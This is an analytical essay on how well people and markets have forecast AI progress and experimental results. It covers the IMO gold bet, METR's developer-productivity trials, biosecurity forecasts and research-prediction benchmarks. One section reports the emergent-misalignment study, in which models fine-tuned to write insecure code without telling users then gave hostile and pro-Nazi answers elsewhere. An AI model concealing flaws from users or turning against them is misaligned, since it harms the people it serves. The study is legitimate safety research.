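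Christiano first thought 2025 was too soon, but raised the probability within a week, without any AI progress in that time, after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. Christiano later called this a classic case of overestimating how difficult tasks in one's own field are.

Yudkowsky and Christiano bet reputation, measured in bits, instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn log₂(16/8) = 1 bit, because he gave that outcome a 16% probability and Christiano gave it 8%. If none did, Christiano would earn log₂(92/84) = 0.13 bits. Yudkowsky won, but both forecasts were poor, with Brier scores of 0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano. Christiano had also warned that the bet would provide little evidence about whether to extrapolate trends, because machine theorem proving had almost no trend.

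A former medallist who had served on the jury of a similar contest thought 8% was too low compared with the 4% for the hardest problem. The commenter wrote that in a year like 2015, a program with special methods for geometry and algebra might score 35 points without being able to do the hard combinatorics in problem 6. In 2025 the best AI systems scored 35 and failed on problem 6, although they were general language models, not collections of special methods.

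### The odds from 2021 to July 2025

In November 2021, the Metaculus crowd gave an AI about an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the same chance Christiano gave. The crowd's median date was 2039. The median on the Metaculus question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* later moved to July 2026, about 13 years earlier.

The wager also had its own market, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which about 2,900 people traded.

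| Date | Price of "yes" | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 58%, then 40% | One trader bet against it |
| July 2024 | About 69% | Google DeepMind reached silver standard |
| Early 2025 | 81% to 85% | OpenAI had announced stronger reasoning models |
| July 2025, before the results | 45% | Public models had done badly on written proofs |
| 19 July 2025 | 93% | OpenAI announced a gold-level score |

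Even at 40%, the play-money traders of 2022 were far more confident than the superforecasters and experts in that year's tournament, who gave less than 10%. The largest jumps came with news of Google DeepMind's silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The price moved 20 points when an online article, later retracted, reported the result early, and 30 points with the official announcement.

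The price then fell by about half between early 2025 and the contest. Traders on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, which covered only the 2025 contest, discussed a study in which leading models scored below 5% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad. One trader explained that developers had trained reasoning models on problems with short answers, so the models took shortcuts that fail in a proof. Google's Gemini 2.5 soon scored about 25% on the same problems, but traders remained doubtful.

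That was a reasonable account of the public models, but a small team inside OpenAI had found a way to train models on work that is hard to check automatically. Its result surprised people who had followed the field for years. In 2021, Steinhardt had asked Alexander Wei, who led the team, for a forecast. Wei predicted that AI would score 30% on MATH by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic.

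A price like this depends on the number of remaining chances as well as the expected trend. In 2022, three qualifying contests remained. If each had the same chance of producing a gold, a price of 40% implied about 16% per contest, since 1 − 0.84³ ≈ 0.41. By July 2025 only one contest was left, so a price of 45% implied a 45% chance at that contest. The implied chance per contest had nearly tripled, although the price had barely changed. Traders in 2022 presumably expected later contests to be more promising, so their views changed less than this calculation suggests.

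The result was weaker evidence about the trend than the jump to 93% suggests. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. The threshold for gold also depends on how well the human contestants do. In 2025 it was 35, and OpenAI and Google both scored exactly that, so one point less would have meant silver. The perfect scores of 2026 were more informative. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that the first came from a Chinese social media company.

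### Why similar questions resolved differently

Olympiad graders marked Google's solutions. OpenAI worked alone and had three former medallists grade its own, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). The piece also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who warns that a team leader can turn students who might not win bronze into reliable gold medallists by giving them extra days, submitting only the best of six attempts, or quietly withdrawing when none succeeds. AI companies could do the same without anyone knowing.

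Christiano had tried to rule out unfair methods before the contest. An AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check, but it had to keep to the human time limit. A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best, but Christiano would accept its own grading if it looked defensible. Even so, traders disagreed for months about whether a model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems in 2025. Yudkowsky had spoken of the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", and Christiano would have given that looser version a 10% probability instead of 8%.

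Other questions set different conditions. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* was loosely worded. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* excluded unreleased models. Polymarket's question, whose trades appear in Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, depended on two outside bodies, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize. The Grand Challenge required developers to make their AI open source before the contest, and neither company had released its AI that way.

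| Question | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, the wager | Christiano or Yudkowsky accepts the result | Yes |
| Manifold, loosely worded | An AI gets gold | Yes |
| Manifold, public models | The public could use the AI beforehand | No |
| Polymarket, 2025 | The Grand Challenge or AIMO Prize shows a win | "Yes" fell to 0.1 cents |

These conditions explain much of the disagreement between prices. In spring 2025 a trader noticed that real-money markets priced an AI gold medal at the IMO at about 30%, while Manifold priced it at 70%. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, which also required outside verification, had "yes" at 30 cents. If all these traders had agreed that gold was 70% likely, a 30% price would imply a 43% chance (30/70) that a gold would satisfy the stricter rules.

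In 2026 the price fell even though AI systems did well. Polymarket reused its rule, and before the contest Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* listed "yes" at 82 cents. After several systems had earned perfect scores, the chance on Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* was only 15% to 22%. Traders had apparently realised that even a perfect score might not count, so someone who saw only the price would have wrongly concluded that AI had failed.

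Private bettors can drop an awkward condition from a forecasting question. The 2023 post *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet that copied the terms of the Metaculus question but allowed a closed-source AI to count, and named a judge for disputes.

### What prices can show about a trend

A market on a fixed score is more useful for judging a trend than a market on a medal. In 2025, Manifold traders gave a 47% chance that a Chinese AI would beat o3's December 2024 score on FrontierMath by the end of the year. That price covers only one threshold and one date, but several such prices would show the direction traders expect. If they gave even odds that a record score would pass 40% by June, 60% by December and 70% by the following June, they would be expecting progress to slow from 20 points in the first six months to 10 in the next six.

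Questions about which company ranks first don't measure how quickly AI is improving. The price of "Google has the best model in December" can stay the same whether every company's models improve quickly or not at all. Such prices may also reveal little about how well the models perform, as two questions about whether Google would beat OpenAI at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad show. One paid nothing for a tie and stood at 2%. The other, Manifold's *Google beats OpenAI in the IMO 2025?*, paid half for a tie and stood at 48%. The 46-point difference is half the probability of a tie, so traders thought a tie was 92% likely. They had probably already seen both companies' results, but the prices would have been the same if both had scored zero.

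Many AI markets are also too small for their prices to be very informative. Manifold's market *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* had 19 traders. Polymarket's 2025 Olympiad question attracted about $1 million from 929 traders, but the 2026 version had only about $10,000. Most of the money is bet on other topics. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, sports made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's when prediction markets were trading billions of dollars a month.

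Traders gain less from correcting a wrong price when they must wait years for the payout. The trader who pushed the wager's market down to 40% in 2022 called the bet a steal but complained that it would lock up the money. To someone sure that the true chance was 8%, a "no" share would be worth 92 cents on average. At a market price of 40%, that share costs 60 cents, which gives a return of about 13% a year over three and a half years. At a price of 12%, the return is only 1.3% a year, less than a savings account often pays. The price could therefore stay at one and a half times the true chance, and nobody would have a good reason to correct it. The problem is worst for unlikely events several years away, and an early forecast of a turning point would have to be about such an event.

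People with inside knowledge can make prices more accurate, but usually only shortly before the news comes out. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, prosecutors accuse a Google engineer of making more than $1.2 million on Polymarket with confidential company information. Those bets were about Google's annual search rankings, according to Arise TV's *Google Engineer Charged With Insider Trading*, but employees who have seen an unreleased model's scores could bet on those scores too. Other traders may then stay away, because the person betting against them might already know the answer.

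## Predicting the results of experiments on AI

Most of the forecasts so far were about when AI would reach some level. People can also forecast the result of an experiment, where the main question is often the direction of the effect, such as whether an AI tool makes its users faster or slower. There may be no trend to extend, so forecasters have to reason from similar studies and from what they know about the tool.

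### A trial of AI coding tools

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure how much AI tools helped experienced programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

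| Source of the estimate | Change in working time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economists | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

By chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder. To correct for this, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

ln T = α + β·A + δ·ln F + ε,

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's own forecast of the time without AI, and ε is random error. The effect of AI is then e^β − 1. Without the correction, the slowdown would have been 34%.

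METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown, which only just excludes zero, so the direction of the effect is not certain. The forecasts were much more clearly wrong, because even a 2% slowdown is 26 percentage points from the developers' forecast and about 40 from the experts'.

### What the forecasters missed

The experts had detailed information about the study, including which projects it covered and how much AI experience the developers had. They also had a little money at stake. An expert who predicted a 38% saving would still have earned about $20 of a possible $50.

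Earlier studies probably misled the experts. Two experiments had found that AI made programmers 56% and 21% faster, which average 38.5%, almost exactly what the experts forecast. But the study with the larger effect asked people to write a very basic web server from scratch. That is much easier for an AI model than changing a large, ten-year-old program, as the developers in METR's trial did, and those developers already knew their code well.

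Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and complex. The AI was also unreliable (developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions) and lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. The evidence was against six others and unclear for ten. The study had too few tasks to firmly establish any one of these explanations on its own.

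The developers' optimism matters most for forecasting, because they could choose not to use AI even when the trial allowed it. If they had known when AI would help, they would have used it only on those tasks, and access to it could hardly have slowed them down. A forecaster who assumed that experienced people use their tools sensibly would have ruled out the slowdown that the trial found. Even after finishing, the developers thought AI had made them 20% faster.

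They were better at judging which tasks AI would help with more, though they could not tell where it would stop helping. Their time estimates correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to help most.

### The follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report that AI now seemed to save time, though the confidence intervals for both groups of developers include zero. Ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

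The results are hard to interpret because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has two equally long sets of tasks, and AI saves 10% of the time on one set and 60% on the other. The true saving is 35%, but if the developer submits only the first set, the measured saving will be 10%. One participant admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

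METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made more people decline. Participants who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that its estimates were probably lower limits on the true time saving, and only very weak evidence of its size.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) presents estimates meant to account for the missing tasks and developers. Under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, the overall speed-up rose from 6% to about 20%, still only about half of what the experts had forecast for the older tools.

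The same kind of selection may have made the 2025 slowdown look worse than it was. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the original trial says they held back important or daunting tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. They also warned that it would be a mistake to still be citing the result three months later.

AI most likely slowed these developers down in early 2025 and sped them up by the end of the year. If so, the experts were initially wrong about the direction of the effect, but people who assumed the slowdown would last were soon wrong too.

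METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) described a design that avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI. METR gave every participant eight hours to make the same training program run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone used AI, the result doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

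Forecasters of such effects also have to specify which outcome they are predicting. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI coding tools raised coding productivity more than software output. With AI agents, code review became a bottleneck. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict that AI would speed up coding at a firm but wrongly predict that the firm would finish more software.

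### Forecasting what had nearly happened

For its 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate how AI would affect the risk of an epidemic. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

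Most participants expected AI to match the best team of virologists only after 2030. The experts thought this capability would multiply the risk by five. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then measured how well the teams did and found that OpenAI's o3 could already match the best one in April 2025, at least five years earlier than most participants had expected.

This kind of error can come from misjudging how fast AI is improving or from not knowing how good it already is. Suppose the threshold is a score of 60%, the best model scores 50%, and the best score rises by 20 points a year. It will reach the threshold in six months. A forecaster who knows the speed but thinks the best score is 0% will predict three years, and one who knows the score but expects a gain of only 2 points a year will predict five. Someone who sees only their predicted dates can't tell which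 mistake each forecaster made, and showing them the current score would correct only the first mistake.

The institute concluded that experts were underestimating current models. It also reported that AI had reached some of the capabilities in the months after the survey, so participants were partly predicting future events. But to be more than five years off about something only months away, they must either have thought that AI was much further from the threshold than it was or have expected almost no progress. They also had to guess how well the virologists would do, because the team comparison came after the survey. The institute could have separated these errors by asking participants to estimate the current AI score and the virologists' score as well as a date.

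### Test scores and practical help

Forecasters made the opposite error about whether AI would help novices in a real laboratory. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result of a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to learn three laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use the AI models of mid-2025. The table shows the share expected to complete all three tasks.

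| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists, median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters, median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters, median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecasts of the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the other two groups. The trial shows that the forecasts were too high. If the two groups of novices were about the same size, roughly four of 77 people succeeded with AI, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 13%. That excludes even the superforecasters' 16%. Roughly five people succeeded without AI, and a difference of one person does not show that AI made people worse.

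The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, even for novices working without AI. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The superforecasters' predictions were the most accurate, but the groups were small, and Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between them.

In the two biology studies, people underestimated AI's test scores but overestimated how much it would help novices. These results can both be true because a model can answer questions about a failed experiment better than a virologist without being able to teach a novice to handle cells. After learning the trial's result, the forecasters still expected an upward trend, but a very slow one, with only 7% of novices with AI succeeding in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

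### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, researchers including Owain Evans published an unexpected finding. They had trained language models on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user about them. The models then gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code, including answers sympathetic to Nazism. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not occur when the training examples contained secure code or presented the insecure code as educational.

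Before publishing, the researchers surveyed other researchers to check whether they would have predicted the result (description reprinted in Boing Boing, 2025). Respondents rated how surprising they found each item on a long list that mixed the real results with other plausible ones, without knowing which were real. Overall, they found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

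This is better evidence than people's memories of what they expected. After the results came out, many people on Twitter said they had expected them, and *On Emergent Misalignment* argues that most of them were misremembering. One critic thought it straightforward that a model trained to work against users in one area would do so in others. That reasoning fits the results, including the lack of any effect from educational examples, but explaining the results afterwards doesn't show that anyone would have predicted them. Evans told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that had predicted the finding.

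Evans also called it "a little survey", and it shows little more than that the researchers who answered were surprised. A rating of "highly surprising" could mean a probability of 1% to one person and 15% to another, so there is no way to calculate a Brier score. Respondents might also have expected some wider bad behaviour and been surprised only by its extreme form. In that case, they would have been right about the direction of the effect but wrong about its size.

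The survey also doesn't show that researchers are poor at predicting experiments in general, because the team already had a striking result when it asked the question. If researchers run 50 independent experiments and each has a 2% chance of a bizarre outcome, there is a 64% chance of at least one, even if everyone's probabilities are perfectly calibrated. To judge the respondents, one would need to know how they rated results that weren't chosen for being surprising.

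The finding also raised the question of whether better models would be less prone to the problem. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk given that April, Evans (2025) reported that the effect was stronger in OpenAI's newer GPT-4.1 and persisted in reasoning models. As with inverse scaling, results from a few successive models can't show whether the trend will last.

### Which idea will work better?

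*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested how well language models can predict, from descriptions of two research ideas, which one did better on a set of benchmarks. The ideas might be, for example, two ways of getting past a model's safety training. The 1,585 test pairs came from papers published after the underlying model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the answers.

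The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 other pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. The trained model chose the better idea 77% of the time on the full test. On questions about language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time, far more often than the 25 human experts the researchers had recruited for comparison. OpenAI's o3, without the special training, did no better than guessing, even with the same search tool.

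The failure of o3 suggests that success required practice on thousands of past results, not just general ability. Human researchers get such feedback slowly, because they may spend months on one idea. An accuracy of 77% would be useful in practice. If it held for every pair, a knockout contest among eight ideas would pick the best one 46% of the time (0.77³), compared with 12.5% for guessing.

Later tests compared AI with researchers' opinions or choices. TASTE, an Anthropic benchmark, has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic estimated that an experienced researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Its Fable 5 model agreed 60% of the time, but with so few pairs the margin of error is about 10 points, so the model may have done little better than chance. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of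 their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human research communities.

These tests don't measure the ability to predict experimental results, because a proposal that most experts dislike may still work, and a field can spend a year on ideas that fail.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments and learn from the results. Jaffe and Sherburn built eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. The tested model only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran the experiments. This agent was the same in every run. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on one high-end chip. They tested 20 models, usually six times per problem. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each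 problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

The main measure is the computing time a human expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed, so a model that takes 20 hours to match an expert's 40-hour result gets a 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per attempt on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, averaged 0.07.

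By this measure, efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. But the quality of the final results, regardless of how quickly a model reached them, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration.

The two trends can differ because late improvements in score take a lot of computing time. Suppose an expert's score reaches 0.9 after 10 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that needs 40 hours to reach 0.9 has an efficiency of 10/40 = 0.25. If the next model reaches 1.0 in 40 hours, its final score is only 11% higher, but its efficiency is four times as high. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore have come from models reaching the range where experts' progress slows.

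Forecasts that use the efficiency trend depend heavily on this choice of measure. As an illustration, Jaffe and Sherburn put the 3-month doubling time into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. Their problems can be scored quickly and reliably, unlike much real research. When they hid the scoring rule on four problems, the two models they tested were about half as efficient, but with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant.

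The models also had weaknesses that a single efficiency score doesn't show. The best human experts measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the human solutions.

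They also tested prediction directly by asking models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from four of the problems. The models saw a description of each experiment and the results of earlier ones in the same attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the typical change between experiments, so a miss of 2 points counts as 0.5 if scores usually change by 4. Predicting no change from the last score gave an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because repeating the same experiment gives slightly different scores.

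The best models had closed about half of that gap. The average error had fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and on the fitted trend, models would not close 90% of the gap until October 2030. Models' predictions of results were therefore improving much more slowly than their research efficiency.

Making a model think longer between experiments may make it more efficient. When Jaffe and Sherburn required Claude Opus 5 to do this, it often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results and decided in advance what would make it stop an experiment. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, but the confidence interval ran from a 14% fall to a 118% rise. The model also searched the literature more widely, so any gain may not have come from the predictions.

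## What the errors have in common

People have offered several general explanations for errors in AI forecasts, such as that forecasters underestimate benchmark results or rely on old figures. The table lists forecasts from the main cases so that readers can check each explanation against all of them. "Under" means AI did more, earned more or mattered more than forecasters expected.

| Forecasters | Subject | Horizon | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
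|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind crowd | MATH, June 2022 | 9 months | 12.7% | 50.3% | Under |
| Hypermind crowd | Adversarial CIFAR-10, June 2022 | 9 months | 70.4% | 66.6% | Over |
| Steinhardt | MATH, June 2023 | 1 year | 73% | 69.6% | Slightly over |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 3 years | 2.3% chance | Happened | Under |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Problem of Millennium Prize rank | Open | 2054 | 2026 | Under |
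| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 1 year | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench, end of 2025 | 1 year | 62% | 82% | Under |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 1 year | 88% | 80.9% | Over |
| AI Digest survey | Revenue of three AI companies | 1 year | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Under |
| AI Digest survey | Public concern about technology | 1 year | 2% | 0.6% | Over |
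| AI 2027 | Overall pace in 2025 | 9 months | 100% | About 65% | Over |
| Expert panel (LEAP) | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 16 months | Below 32% | 94% by September | Under |
| Expert panel (LEAP) | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 8 months | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Probably under |
| Biology experts | AI matches best virology team | Open | After 2030 | April 2025 | Under |
| Machine-learning experts | Programmers' time with AI | Experiment | 38% less | 19% more | Over |
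| Biology and general forecasters | Novices who finish lab tasks with AI | Experiment | 27% | 5.2% | Over |

The table was built to include errors in both directions, so counting rows can't show which kind is more common. But underestimates and overestimates tend to concern different subjects. Seven of the eight underestimates are about tests or mathematics, while four of the seven overestimates are about something else, such as how much AI helps people.

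### Low expectations and narrow intervals

The most commonly reported error is that forecasters underestimate scores on published benchmarks. The Hypermind crowd did this in 2021, as did both groups in the 2022 tournament on all three test scores and the expert panel on FrontierMath. Metaculus forecasters also underestimated benchmark scores, but they overestimated hardware and the number of AI papers, so they were not simply pessimistic about AI.

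AI Digest's survey for 2025 is the best evidence against a universal bias. The median respondent predicted 90% of the actual gain, averaged over the survey's five benchmarks.

People who knew a benchmark well could even overestimate progress on it. In May 2025 a writer at Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, expected the record to clearly pass 50% by the end of the year, but it reached only 40.7%. The writer later thought that even 75% would have been a reasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half are at graduate level, so a model that could solve both kinds should score about 75%. The writer blamed the error on overreacting to o3's jump in score and on relying on these levels. The levels poorly predicted which problems models could solve, partly because models could guess some answers from an informal argument.

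Another proposed bias is that forecasters are overconfident. In 2022, two of four results fell outside Hypermind's 90% intervals, and only 58% of the AI Digest respondents' 80% intervals for revenue contained the outcome. *AI forecasting two years in* compares two forecasts of the 2024 MATH record that had similar medians (80.7% from Steinhardt and 80% from the tournament's AI experts). Steinhardt's 95th percentile was 97.5%, and the experts' was 95%. With another year of information, Metaculus gave a 7% chance that the result would exceed Steinhardt's 95th percentile, close to the ideal 5%, and a 15% chance that it would exceed the experts'.

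On the five benchmarks in AI Digest's survey, 81% of the 80% intervals contained the result, almost exactly the share expected from well-calibrated forecasts. This is weaker evidence of good calibration than it looks, because hundreds of people were forecasting the same five results. If a result lands near the middle of most people's forecasts, nearly everyone's interval will contain it, even if the intervals are narrow.

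Forecasters also seem to have been underconfident in an earlier Metaculus series from 2019 and 2020, which had 23 resolved yes-or-no questions. In Prieto's analysis for Open Philanthropy, roughly doubling their log-odds gave the best fit, which would turn a stated 70% into about 85%. The evidence is thin, since the margin of error just includes perfect calibration.

### Scales and starting points

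Todd admits treating every percentage point as an equal amount of progress. If ability rises steadily in log-odds, anyone who does this will predict too little progress near the bottom of the scale and too much near the top. The cases fit this pattern fairly well. Forecasts were too low for MATH in 2022 (which started at 7%), OSWorld (25%) and Cybench (35%), and too high for MATH in 2023 (50%), SWE-bench Verified (at least 55%) and adversarial images (67%). MMLU in 2023 is an exception, since forecasts were too low even though it started at 67.5%.

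The forecasts themselves show less sign of the mistake. In 2021, the Hypermind crowd predicted scores of 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52% on MATH in successive years. Those steps are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 in log-odds, so the crowd was not extrapolating in a straight line in percentage points. Its curve had a plausible shape but rose much too slowly.

The expert panel's forecasts for the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro also have a different problem, which is that they predict a slowdown. The record was 7%, and the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030. Predicted progress falls from 7 percentage points a year to about 5, and in log-odds from 0.8 a year to 0.3, so changing the scale would not have removed the slowdown.

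Outdated starting figures are a simpler source of error. The revenue figure in AI Digest's survey was 27% too low, so a forecaster who applied the correct growth rate to it would still have been 27% too low. The survey's Cybench record was also out of date, and the biology experts apparently did not know how good current models were.

Some respondents also started from an old figure on SWE-bench Verified, but the median forecast was still too high, as Epoch AI points out. A starting figure can itself be too high, as OpenAI's own score for o3 on FrontierMath probably was.

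Even a correct figure may mislead forecasters. One Hypermind participant, commenting on *AI forecasting two years in*, suspected that less informed forecasters had kept their predictions too close to the current scores shown on the site.

### Old trends and practical use

Todd also admits he was wrong to expect that the faster progress since 2024 might slow to its old rate. The expert panel seems to have made the same mistake with the 80% time horizon.

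In other cases, forecasters were right to expect a slowdown. Steinhardt's group correctly predicted that progress on MATH would slow after Minerva. People who answered AI Digest's survey after o3's announcement expected some slowdown on FrontierMath and should have expected more. In both cases, one system had jumped ahead on one test. The growth in time horizons, by contrast, had continued through many models from several companies, so it was much less likely to be a one-off.

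A forecast between two trends isn't necessarily biased. Suppose the old trend implies a time horizon of 4 hours, the new one implies 8, and a forecaster thinks both are equally likely. A forecast of 6 hours has the smallest expected squared error, even though the result will probably be close to 4 or 8. Todd's early forecasts were often about halfway between the trends, which was defensible in early 2025. Continuing to forecast that way as evidence for the faster trend built up would have been a mistake, but Todd had stopped by the end of 2025.

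The last proposed bias is treating test scores as a measure of practical usefulness. Becker and colleagues thought it unsurprising that people generally believed AI made programmers faster, given its impressive benchmark results. In their trial, programmers worked more slowly with AI. Forecasters also expected AI to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did.

Revenue is the main counterexample. Someone who overrates how useful AI is should also overestimate how much customers will pay for it, but AI Digest's respondents underestimated revenue by nearly half. Epoch AI read 33 respondents' reasons and found that many had extrapolated two- to threefold annual growth, well below the actual rate.

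Forecasts about biology went wrong in both directions. AI Digest's respondents underestimated OpenAI's risk rating for biological and similar weapons, while forecasters in the laboratory trial overestimated its result. But the two outcomes measured different things, since OpenAI was rating what its models could do and the trial counted people who finished the work.

### Forecasts that expected too much

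Adversarial robustness is the clearest case of slow progress on a benchmark. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) listed the most robust CIFAR-10 model at 75.28% in July 2026, up from 66.6% four years earlier. That is a gain of about 0.1 a year in log-odds, compared with about 1.2 a year on MATH between mid-2022 and the end of 2024.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues offer an explanation in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). The standard defence is to attack the training images at every step, which makes each step take about nine times as much computation. The team trained models of many sizes on different amounts of artificial data and fitted curves to the results. Their best model reached 74%, and the curves flattened near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips.

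In a small test, people also seem to score only about 90% on the attacked images. The attack had changed roughly a tenth of the pictures so much that their original labels no longer fit. So the highest achievable score on this benchmark is well below 100%, but the record is still far below that.

The recent plateau may partly reflect how few people are still working on robustness, since all 98 models in Bunzel's CIFAR-10 comparison date from 2018 to 2024. Robustness also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. The most robust model gets 93.6% of them right, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model, which gives companies a reason not to use the robust one.

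The survey's forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified was too high, and so was AI 2027's forecast of a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, the best score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. Some survey respondents had argued that scores rise quickly on the steep part of the S-curve, which is true for a benchmark in the middle of its range. An S-curve is steepest at 50%. It rises 81% as fast at 72% and only 42% as fast at 88%, so the argument was already weaker when respondents used it. Faulty problems in the benchmark then made the remaining gains even harder.

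AI 2027 overestimated progress, but by how much depends on how its predictions are averaged. Seven of its 15 numerical predictions for 2025 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so counting every prediction equally gives a faster pace than grouping them by subject. The gap between forecast and actual progress may be growing for time horizons. A central run of the model behind the scenario was on pace in 2025, but it puts the 80% horizon at about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's highest figure in November was 27 hours, for 50% success. METR had changed its tasks by then, but the difference in tasks would have to be very large to explain the gap.

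Rounding may have inflated the forecasts of public concern. The starting value was about 0.4%, and Epoch AI suspects that many people simply picked 1% or 2%. For a forecaster who thinks in whole percentages, the smallest possible rise is to 1%, which is more than double the starting value. The few who forecast more than 5% did so because they expected job losses and fears about AI safety to alarm the public, but neither did so on that scale in 2025.

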